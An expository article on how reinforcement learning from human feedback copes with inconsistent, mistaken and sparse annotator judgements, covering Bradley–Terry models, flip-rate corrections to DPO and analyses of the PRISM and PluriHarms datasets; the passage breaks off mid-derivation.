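# Learning from inconsistent and mistaken human feedback: probabilistic error models and their alternatives

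## Learning from human judgements and the problem of contradiction

Learning from human feedback means training a machine on people's judgements of what it does. Engineers use it when they cannot specify good behaviour in advance. A chess program can learn from wins and losses because the rules determine who won, but no rule determines whether a summary reads well or whether a household robot has put the books where its owner wants them. A person who looks at the result can usually tell. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish this approach from ordinary trial-and-error training because a person in the loop defines and keeps refining the objective, which a designer would otherwise have to specify ahead of time.

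Most people have encountered the method through chatbots, and it played a large part in ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022. Language models now write much of the training data for other language models, but Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The people who supply these judgements contradict themselves and each other, make mistakes, and leave most of what the machine does unjudged. Some researchers model how probable each mistake is and use that to infer what the person meant. Others think such models are likely to be wrong or irrelevant, and deal with the contradictions in other ways.

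### How judgements become behaviour

The teacher is the person whose judgements train the learner, called an annotator when paid to label data. The teacher shapes a policy, the rule by which the learner chooses its actions or responses. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The policy picks a move for each screen, and a trajectory is a stretch of play, such as the avatar running up to a skull and jumping over it. For a language model, the situation is the question plus the text the model has produced so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the trajectory is the whole response.

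Teachers can judge such behaviour in several ways. With right/wrong labels, the teacher presses one button when the avatar clears the skull and another when it runs into it; the thumbs up and thumbs down under a chatbot's answer work the same way. With ratings, the teacher scores the behaviour on a scale, for example from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". With comparisons, the teacher chooses the better of two trajectories or two responses. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call labels and ratings absolute feedback, since each judges one behaviour by itself, and comparisons relative feedback.

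Comparisons are the dominant form of feedback for language models, partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. They can also require few judgements. In experiments from 2017 that Zhang and colleagues describe, Christiano and his co-workers showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and needed judgements on as little as 1% of the learner's actions. But each comparison carries little information. Lambert stresses that the winning response is better than its rival but may still be wrong. An annotator who picks an answer with one false date over an answer with three has not endorsed the false date. Some projects ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but then discard the degree and train only on which response won.

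Nobody can sit and judge every move a learner makes in training, so most systems put a reward model in between. This is a learned function that scores behaviour so as to match the teacher's judgements. For a language model the usual recipe has three steps:

1. Engineers train the model to follow instructions at all.
2. They collect comparisons from annotators and fit the reward model to them.
3. The language model produces fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards higher scores) shifts the policy towards whatever scored well.

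The reward model is useful because it can score responses that no human ever saw. For the same reason, a mistake in the teacher's judgement of one response also affects the model's scores for similar responses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For each comparison, training widens the gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing responses, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. Lambert points out that the policy still contains an implicit reward model. The updates are strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to the annotator. This is sensible when the labels are correct, but if the annotator misclicked, the strongest update may be on a pair that the policy had already ranked correctly.

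All of this works well if the judgements are consistent. Zhang and colleagues describe an early test in which Pilarski and co-workers (2011) used a teacher's button presses directly as the learner's reward, with +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for no feedback. The learner found useful policies when the feedback was consistent, but its policies got worse as the feedback became less consistent.

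### Contradiction, error and silence are different troubles

Feedback can go wrong in at least three ways, and researchers often group them together. Metz and colleagues sorted the terms that other researchers use for the quality of feedback, and put "repeatability", "noise", "accuracy" and "mislabeling probability" under the single heading of precision, even though a repeatable answer can be inaccurate.

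Feedback is inconsistent when the judgements cannot all be true of one fixed ranking or target behaviour. A judgement is mistaken when it differs from what the teacher would judge after careful reflection. Feedback is sparse when it covers only a small part of what the learner does. Feedback can have any one of these problems without the other two.

An annotator who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark every response that names Canberra as wrong, even when the same question is repeated. She would change her mind if she checked an atlas, so her judgements are mistaken, but they don't contradict each other. A reward model can fit her labels perfectly, consistency checks will not detect the error, and more labels from her will only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Metz and colleagues observe that systematic error of this kind is hard even to measure when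 human feedback is the only source. Measuring it requires a reference set whose answers are known from elsewhere.

Two annotators with different tastes can produce inconsistent data without either making a mistake. If one wants a short answer to a question about tax and the other also wants the reasoning, and neither would change their mind on reflection, no single ranking can fit both sets of comparisons. Metz and colleagues distinguish this case from the variation that appears when the same person answers the same question repeatedly. When a single teacher has a settled view that doesn't change, a direct contradiction does imply at least one error, but it doesn't show which answer was wrong.

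A contradiction can also come from the learner's assumptions about how people choose. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026), a paper on how to find out a person's attitude to financial risk, lists misperceived outcomes and wrong answers among the sources of inconsistency. It also gives an example in which a person's choices between gambles follow cumulative prospect theory, under which people can treat losses differently from gains and distort probabilities. The person's answers contain no mistakes, but they don't fit the textbook theory of expected utility, so an analyst who assumes that theory ends up with a set of candidate preferences that excludes the true one.

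Sparsity looks like the mildest of the three problems. A teacher who judges forty trajectories out of a million may get all forty right and never contradict himself, but countless reward models will agree with him on those forty and disagree with each other about the rest. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026), from the neighbouring field of decision analysis, explicitly distinguishes the problem of a person who hesitates or cannot answer from that of a person whose answers the chosen model cannot represent. The natural remedy for a gap is to show the person cases that two models would treat differently, where both models fit the existing answers, and ask again. Asking again does not help when the annotator holds a mistaken belief, as in the Sydney example.

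In practice, sparse feedback, mistakes and inconsistency occur together and make each other worse. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) starts from the observation that one person can reasonably be asked for about a hundred judgements, but not thousands. To learn more from each question, a learner can pick the pairs on which several candidate reward models disagree most. Those pairs often looked identical to the humans, who also made labelling mistakes. So a method for coping with sparse feedback can produce questions that are easy to get wrong. Sparsity also hides inconsistency, since a teacher who sees each pair only once cannot give it conflicting answers. Inconsistency becomes visible when many similar moments are judged. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a study with 50 evaluators, found very different ratings for nearly identical stretches of behaviour.

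### One teacher, five answers

A simple example shows what a learner can do about a contradiction. A teacher compares responses A and B five times, preferring A four times and B once.

Suppose the learner treats every judgement as a hard fact. It then needs scores under which A beats B and B beats A, because the teacher said both, and no such scores exist. This problem is familiar in decision analysis, where many methods assume that answers are reliable and do not conflict. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) therefore begins by checking whether any scoring function is compatible with what the person said. Here the check fails, so the learner cannot treat every judgement as a hard fact.

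One option is to give up certainty about each answer. Suppose that on every occasion the teacher names the better response with probability C, independently of the other occasions, and that before the first answer A and B were equally likely to be the better one. If A is better, four right answers and one wrong one have a probability proportional to C⁴(1 − C). If B is better, the same five answers contain one right and four wrong, which gives C(1 − C)⁴. Dividing out what the two have in common leaves the probability that A is better:

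C³ / (C³ + (1 − C)³)

The exponent 3 is four minus one, so only the difference between the counts matters. Zhang and colleagues give the same formula for right/wrong labels, from a method called Advise. With C at 0.8, the probability that A is better is about 98.5%, so the learner treats the fifth answer as almost certainly a mistake. With C at 0.6, the probability is only 77%. At 0.5 the teacher answers at random, and the learner gets no information from the five answers. At 0.2, B is almost certainly better, because this teacher is usually wrong. The five answers are equally probable if A is better and the teacher is right four times in five, or if B is better and the teacher is wrong four times in five, so the value of C has to come from another source.

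Other formulas lead to a different interpretation of the same answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one item to another rises with the difference between their hidden scores. The four-to-one split then measures how far apart the scores of A and B are, and the one dissenting answer is to be expected when those scores are fairly close.

A learner can also tolerate contradictory comparisons without using probability. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020), a paper on cautious decision-making, allows each comparison to fail by some amount and caps the total. Suppose "A over B" means A must outscore B by at least one point, and "B over A" means the reverse. If the learner puts A exactly one point ahead, the four majority answers hold and the fifth misses by two points, which is the smallest total possible. A tie would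 miss by five points in all, and putting B one point ahead would miss by eight. A cap below two leaves no solution, while any cap from two up to just under five permits only scores with A ahead. With a cap of four, A's lead could be anything from a third of a point to three points, and a cautious learner plans for whichever of these leads would be worst for it. Somebody has to choose the cap, just as somebody had to choose C. The cap limits the total size of the errors but not how often they happen.

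The learner can also handle the contradiction in blunter ways. It can find the smallest set of answers responsible for the conflict and discard one or more of them. Dropping the single vote for B clears every conflict, whereas keeping it would mean dropping the four votes for A. The learner can also rank answers by credibility, an idea that *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* also describes. If the teacher gave the fifth answer after reading both responses carefully and the other four after only a glance, B may win despite having fewer votes. Or the learner can keep all five answers and balance them, for example by offering A four times in five and B once.

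A probabilistic method assigns each judgement a likelihood given what the teacher really wants, and uses these likelihoods to infer what that is. The formula that supplies the likelihoods is the method's error model. A non-probabilistic method bounds, balances, drops or overrules judgements without assigning a probability to each error. Kaufmann and colleagues associate the probabilistic treatment with unreliable teachers and more direct methods with reliable ones, but the budget and the credibility ranking show that learning from an unreliable teacher does not require a probabilistic method.

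Working systems often discard some judgements and model the rest probabilistically. Lambert describes contracts for preference data in which the buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches for poor quality. The standard reward model then trained on the remainder is a Bradley–Terry model, which treats each judgement as a draw from a probability distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), which deals with highly inconsistent feedback from many people, adds a constraint of adjustable strength to stabilise reward learning. Such a constraint can be added to a probabilistic reward model without identifying which judgements were mistaken.

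Researchers hold five main views on how to learn from contradictory judgements. The simplest is that errors are random slips around a true preference, so the occasional vote for B will average out over enough answers. Others reply that errors have causes, such as fatigue or a false belief, and that the learner should model the teacher as well as the task. A third group does not try to explain the errors and seeks a learner that performs tolerably under any errors up to some limit. Where the judgements come from people who really do disagree, a fourth group would balance them against each other rather than look for one true ranking behind them. The last group would settle conflicts by rules and arguments, so that whether the vote for B is accepted depends on the reason the teacher can give for it.

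## Why human teachers contradict themselves or stay silent

How a learner should treat the single vote for B depends on why the teacher cast it. She may have clicked the wrong button, had no view about either response, or found the two so close that she could have chosen either. The label records only her choice, so these cases look identical in the data.

Survey researchers have a way of separating such causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply it to annotation and treat each label as a measurement with three sources of error:

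label = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true value for the item. β is error from the item, which may be ambiguous or hard to read. ρ is error from the annotator's lasting traits, such as a lack of expertise, and σ is error from momentary circumstances. If the same annotator labels the same item twice, μ, β and ρ don't change, so any difference between the two labels comes from σ. In one of their examples, an annotator labels the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true and later false, and asking again would reveal this error. In another, an annotator without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures both times, like the annotator who was wrong about Sydney.

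### Seven causes of contradiction

The simplest cause is inattention. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries signed up to talk to language models and score the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. In one exchange, the model failed and repeated the participant's message word for word. The participant gave this response a 1 and an identical copy of it a 47. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who found this case, infer in the ICML paper *Position* that the participant did not read one of the two copies properly.

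People also answer questions on which they have no opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Offering "I don't know" as an option changes the spread of answers a great deal. One PRISM participant wrote "Hello" and scored the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100. Those scores probably don't reflect a preference about greetings.

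Sometimes a person cares about the question but works out the answer on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. In the best-known experiments, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of the equivalent 10% mortality rate. People also sometimes choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher rating, so even careful annotators can contradict themselves when a project collects both kinds of feedback. In PRISM, one participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the model's noncommittal answer at both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the score depended on whether the participant happened to see the answer as balanced or evasive.

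Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a learner can reasonably infer a weak preference for A if an annotator chooses A in 75% of the contexts where she sees the pair. Someone with no opinion might choose A just as often only because it usually appeared on the left.

Annotators also disagree because they interpret their instructions differently. "Helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. For example, a person in Geneva asks where to get help for elderly parents who keep falling, and the model kindly suggests local organisations for seniors without naming one in Geneva. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean supportive might give this reply a high score, while one who takes it to mean easy to act on might not. Having the same annotators score the reply again would not reveal the difference,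 because each would give the same score, so researchers have to compare groups of annotators statistically or ask them in interviews what they took "helpful" to mean.

Teachers can contradict themselves without being confused when two responses are almost equally good, because a trivial change in mood or in the order of presentation can change which one they prefer. PRISM's design produces many such pairs. The opening message of each conversation went to up to four different models, but from the second turn on, the participant scored two responses sampled from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that these same-model pairs were more alike in style and content and had closer scores.

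Fatigue makes most of the other causes worse. Chew and colleagues list fatigue, distraction and hunger among the things that lead a competent annotator to label the same item differently. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, and the researchers told the models to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, partly to avoid tiring the participants. An annotator who starts by reading both responses in full may be choosing by length an hour later. Since fatigue builds up during a session, the errors it causes are likely to cluster towards the end.

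The teacher's standard can also rise as the learner improves. Suppose a teacher judges each action by whether it is better than what the robot usually does. Early in training, the robot's typical action is worth 2 out of 10, so the teacher approves of an action worth 6. Weeks later, the typical action is worth 7, and the teacher criticizes the same action. These judgements look contradictory if the learner treats them as ratings of the action itself, although the teacher has applied one rule throughout. Improvement can also create near-ties, because a policy that has settled on one way of answering produces pairs of answers that hardly differ.

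### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure this in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*. For the second, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that converts text into numbers to find pairs of items with similar meaning that the same annotator had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

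These figures overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant may have liked one response better than the other. A robustness check in the appendices found 43,933 similar PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the 19.9%.

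The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected annotators to rate one prompt in each pair as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. By the definition in the appendices, annotators did so by more than 15 points in 27% of the 392 observations on those four pairs. The total of 240 therefore includes about 106 differences that the researchers considered correct.

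The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner test. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of those observations and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24.2% for two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator rated the first reactor request at 100 and the second at 0. But the average rating also fell by 15 points from the first reactor request to the second. Either the wording influenced many annotators in the same direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or many annotators saw a real difference that the researchers missed. A follow-up survey of 15 participants tested two pairs of reworded harm prompts and found a significant effect for one pair.

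To find out what caused the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by 90 at most. They sorted the pairs by hand and proposed a different treatment for each category.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
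| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about Kanye West, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a remark about leaders of insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

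The percentages are not reliable estimates of how common each cause is. Forty-four pairs is a small sample, and three scores for one greeting can produce up to three of them. All 44 had a gap of at least 15 points, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the consistent answers were also non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on judgement. The researchers asked whether they could imagine anyone holding a stable preference about the content, and if they could not, they leaned towards calling the scores a non-attitude. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers present this as evidence for their categories, but it follows almost directly from the criterion. They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look exactly the same from outside.

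Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 pairs as ratings from different occasions, but the two scores in a pair may come from a single screen. From the second turn on, PRISM participants scored two samples from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same text twice in reply to a short message. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation. In one, the participant thanks the model and it replies with a remark about its investment tips. A participant is unlikely to have reached that exact point twice on separate days. If the scores do come from a single screen, a participant who saw two identical texts and two sliders may have assumed that the researchers wanted two different numbers. The data would still be bad, but they would be poor evidence about whether opinions last.

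*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own preferences. Participants saw pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which used personal information about them. They chose the response they would rather receive and marked it as slightly or much better. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was higher where they had first marked the response "much better" (34 of 46, or 73.9%) than where they had marked it "slightly better" (17 of 29, or 58.6%).

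This fits the idea that near-ties are easy to reverse, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Four more matching answers among the slight preferences would have nearly closed the gap. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversals. But the researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so ordinary pairs could well be harder to judge consistently.

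### Inconsistent annotators and lenient annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue, using a different measure of inconsistency, that random contradictions don't cancel out in the average. They group the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculate the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They divide this by the variance they would expect from grouping that annotator's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings are no more alike within a theme than across themes.

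Annotators with above-median ratios rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than those with below-median ratios, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the harm exceeded 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority vote for 18.6% of prompts.

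The source of the 18.6% is unclear. According to the appendices, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, but the two counts together make 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. If so, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed about one verdict in nine. The choice of prompts also makes flips more likely. Li and colleagues deliberately focused on borderline cases, and 84% of their prompts come from the middle of the range of harm they aimed for, so a modest shift in ratings can move many of them across the threshold of 50. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would flip with a randomly chosen half of the annotators.

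A ceiling effect could account for part of the 13 points. An annotator who finds most things very harmful soon reaches 100 and can't rate a worse prompt any higher, so her ratings bunch together and look consistent. Dividing by the annotator's overall variance corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale throughout, but not for bunching at the top. For example, two annotators might rate four harmless prompts and four dangerous ones, and both give every harmless prompt a 0. The strict annotator gives the dangerous prompts 90, 100, 100 and 100, while the lenient one gives them 40, 60, 80 and 100. Within the dangerous theme, the variance is 25 for the strict annotator and 667 for the lenient one. Their overall variances are about 2,700 and 1,700, so the ratios are roughly 0.01 and 0.4. The lenient annotator therefore appears far more inconsistent by this measure, even though she never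 contradicted herself.

The appendices contain no test for a ceiling effect. An obvious test would be to drop the prompts that many annotators rate near 100 and check whether the 13-point gap remains. A more basic problem is that the measure can penalize annotators for distinguishing mild requests from serious ones. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme should vary, but an annotator who rates every privacy prompt at 90 gets a better consistency score than one who makes that distinction.

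Even if the whole gap is real, it doesn't show that the lenient annotators are wrong, because PluriHarms has no independent record of how harmful each prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model, and they call this an open question.

Their attempt to predict who would be inconsistent is still useful, although it relies on the same ratio. Age, education, politics, personality and experience of online abuse explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. About half of the remaining variation was between harm themes, and only about a ninth was between annotators. Screening out a few unreliable people in advance would therefore not solve the problem, and a project might do better to look at which topics produce erratic ratings.

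### Why feedback is sparse

Feedback costs money. PRISM paid 1,500 participants £9 an hour for 70 minutes each, or roughly £15,000 in total. This produced 68,371 scored responses at a little over 20p each, before other expenses. A reward model has to score far more responses than that, and expert annotators cost more.

Checking for contradictions uses part of the same budget. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that routine projects repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Fuller checks, with reworded questions, delayed retests and interviews, can add 50% or more. When the budget is fixed, each repeated question replaces a new one, so the project collects more data on its teachers' reliability and less on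 the behaviour they are meant to judge.

Discarding doubtful answers shrinks the dataset further. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* began with 972 judgements, excluding retests. The researchers removed 151 for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other irregularities. They then dropped the slight preferences because these had proved less repeatable, which left 291 clear ones.

Effort also declines. Kirk and colleagues required PRISM participants to continue each conversation for at least two turns and encouraged them to vary the length up to ten. They report that participation dropped steeply after the second turn. Some participants may have had nothing more to ask, so this is only indirect evidence of flagging effort. The drop also leaves the dataset with far fewer judgements of how models behave late in a conversation.

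The rating form partly determines whether annotators with no opinion contradict themselves or stay silent. If the form requires a score, an annotator who has no view of a greeting must still choose a number, and may choose a different one next time. If it has a "cannot judge" button, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, she can leave the score blank. The resulting dataset is smaller but contains fewer meaningless scores.

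Some teachers stay silent out of habit. In Montezuma's Revenge, one teacher might press a button only when the avatar jumps over the skull, and another only when it hits the skull. Both may be attentive and consistent, but the first teacher's silence after a collision means disapproval, while the second teacher's silence after a successful jump means approval. A learner that records every silence as 0, as in the early button-press test by Pilarski and co-workers, gives both the same value. To tell them apart, it needs some information about how each teacher uses the buttons.

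## The view that errors are random slips around a true preference

Some causes of contradiction, such as a misclick or a near-tie, occur more or less at random. On the simplest view of inconsistent feedback, a learner can treat every error as random. The learner assumes that the teacher has a fixed preference and that each judgement reports it, with occasional accidental errors.

If the slips are independent and rarer than correct answers, they average out. Suppose a teacher answers each comparison correctly 70% of the time. A majority of five answers to the same question is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. The learner can work out how far to trust any set of answers from the 70% figure alone, without finding out which answers were slips or what caused them.

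Projects rarely ask the same question 25 times, but a reward model can also average out errors across different questions. It scores every response with the same parameters, so hundreds of sound judgements on similar answers can outweigh a misclick on one answer about tax. This averaging helps less when the model is large enough to memorise individual labels.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item varies around a fixed value, following a bell curve, and that the person chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a slightly different curve. Ernst Zermelo had already studied this model in the 1920s, and the psychologist Duncan Luce later derived the same formula from an axiom about choice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*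 (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the formula to train game-playing programs and simulated robots from people's comparisons, and the formula became the standard basis for training chatbots.

### How the Bradley–Terry model works

The model follows from the assumption that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a teacher prefers A to B with probability P, the odds of A over B are P / (1 − P), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the odds of B over C are 2 to 1, the odds of A over C are then 8 to 1. This rule follows from Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

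Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithms of the odds add up along the chain in the way that differences in height do. Each item can therefore have a score r, with

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

and solving for P gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For the teacher who chose A four times and B once, the odds are 4 to 1 and the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. A gap of 2 implies that the teacher will choose the worse option 1 / (1 + e²) of the time, or about 12%. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 240 Elo points.

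Five answers give only a rough estimate of the gap. If the teacher had chosen A all five times, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, so a learner with few answers needs some way to limit extreme scores.

Teachers differ in how reliably they pick the better option, and the rationality coefficient, usually written β, expresses this:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

At β = 0 the teacher picks each option half the time. With a gap of 1.39, she picks the better option 67% of the time at β = 0.5, 80% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 2. Her error rate approaches zero as β grows. Some researchers use the inverse of β and call it a temperature.

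One teacher's comparisons alone cannot determine β, because doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Engineers usually set β to 1 and let the scale of the scores vary instead. β matters when the scores have a fixed scale, such as points in a game, or when several teachers with different reliability judge the same items. Researchers have also fitted it to people's choices. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, uses a Bradley–Terry learner that has no information about the type or degree of its teacher's irrationality, and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inferences.

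The model also rules out stable preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the odds are 4 to 1 that A beats B and 4 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 16 to 1 that A beats C. A teacher who fits the model will still produce a cycle by accident about 7.5% of the time if she judges each of these pairs once, but no set of scores can produce a cycle that persists over many answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report in their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that people do have such cycles, because different qualities decide different comparisons. More data would not average these cycles out.

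To apply the model to video clips, Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by adding up the rewards that the reward model gave to its moments. They then adjusted the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a teacher called two clips equally good, the researchers counted half a choice for each, and they dropped pairs the teacher could not compare.

Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. The learner mastered most of the games and robot tasks with at most five hours of their time, and learned new behaviours such as a backflip from about an hour of feedback. On some tasks it did better learning from people than from the true score, possibly because people reward progress that the score ignores. So the method tolerated ordinary human error, at least in tasks where a viewer can quickly see which clip is better.

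### Errors that don't shrink as the gap grows

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a teacher comparing two options whose rewards differ by 10 should choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real annotators misclick more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. They did not measure this rate, but reasoned that people have some constant probability of error even when the right answer is obvious.

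Half of all random answers are correct by luck, so this assumption is equivalent to a flip rate of 5% on top of the Bradley–Terry model. With a flip rate of e, the probability that the data show A as the winner becomes

e + (1 − 2e) × P(A over B)

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same formula to model reversed labels in a search for new materials.

The adjustment limits how much a single misclick can influence training. The usual penalty for a judgement is −ln of the probability the model assigns to it. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a misclick at a gap of 10 has a penalty of about 10. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, any misclick has a probability of at least 5%, so the penalty never exceeds 3.

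A simpler model leaves out the scores. The teacher knows which option is better, but the recorded choice is the opposite with the same probability e for every pair. The three models predict very different patterns of error.

| Gap between scores | Errors under Bradley–Terry | Errors under a constant flip rate of 10% | Errors under Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 10% | 39% |
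| 1 | 27% | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| 4 | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 10% | 5% |

A constant flip rate assumes that an obvious judgement is as likely to be reversed as a difficult one. That suits a faulty button or a careless data-entry clerk, but it suits a careful annotator less well, since her errors should occur mostly when the options are nearly tied. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates both constant-rate errors and errors that depend on how close the options are, and treats the second kind as more realistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) goes further and lets the flip probability depend on the content of the responses.

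The small retest of people's preferences over ChatGPT answers also suggests that errors fall as the gap between answers grows, but the evidence is too weak to show how quickly.

### Correcting the training loss for flips

A learner that knows the flip rate can correct for it during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a convenient example because the whole method is defined by one loss, a number that training tries to minimise.

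Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning for language models: earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model. The best policy for this goal has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

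r = λ × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a gap m, which is λ times the difference between the two logarithms. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for a comparison:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−m))

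Many papers write β for λ, although it is a different quantity from the rationality coefficient.

Each label pushes the gap towards the recorded winner, with a strength equal to the probability the policy currently gives to the opposite label. At a gap of 2 in favour of the better response, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.12 and a flipped label pushes back with 0.88. If 12% of the labels are flipped, the many weak pushes from correct labels cancel the few strong pushes from flipped ones, and the gap stays at 2.

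This explains why ordinary DPO still ranks the two responses correctly when fewer than half the labels are flipped and there is enough data, although it underestimates the gap between them. Suppose a teacher always prefers the better response, but 30% of her labels are flipped in recording. The estimated gap then stops growing at ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, whereas with clean labels it would keep growing.

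Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias with a corrected loss for any flip rate e below one half:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss as labelled − e × loss with labels swapped) / (1 − 2e)

The proof is short. Call the loss under the true label T and the loss under the opposite label S. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is true, and the corrected loss is ((1 − e)T − eS) / (1 − 2e). With probability e the label is flipped, so T and S change places and the corrected loss is ((1 − e)S − eT) / (1 − 2e). Now average the two cases:

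- T has a total weight of ((1 − e)² − e²) / (1 − 2e). The top line simplifies to 1 − 2e, so the weight is 1.
- S has a total weight of (−e(1 − e) + e(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e), which is 0.

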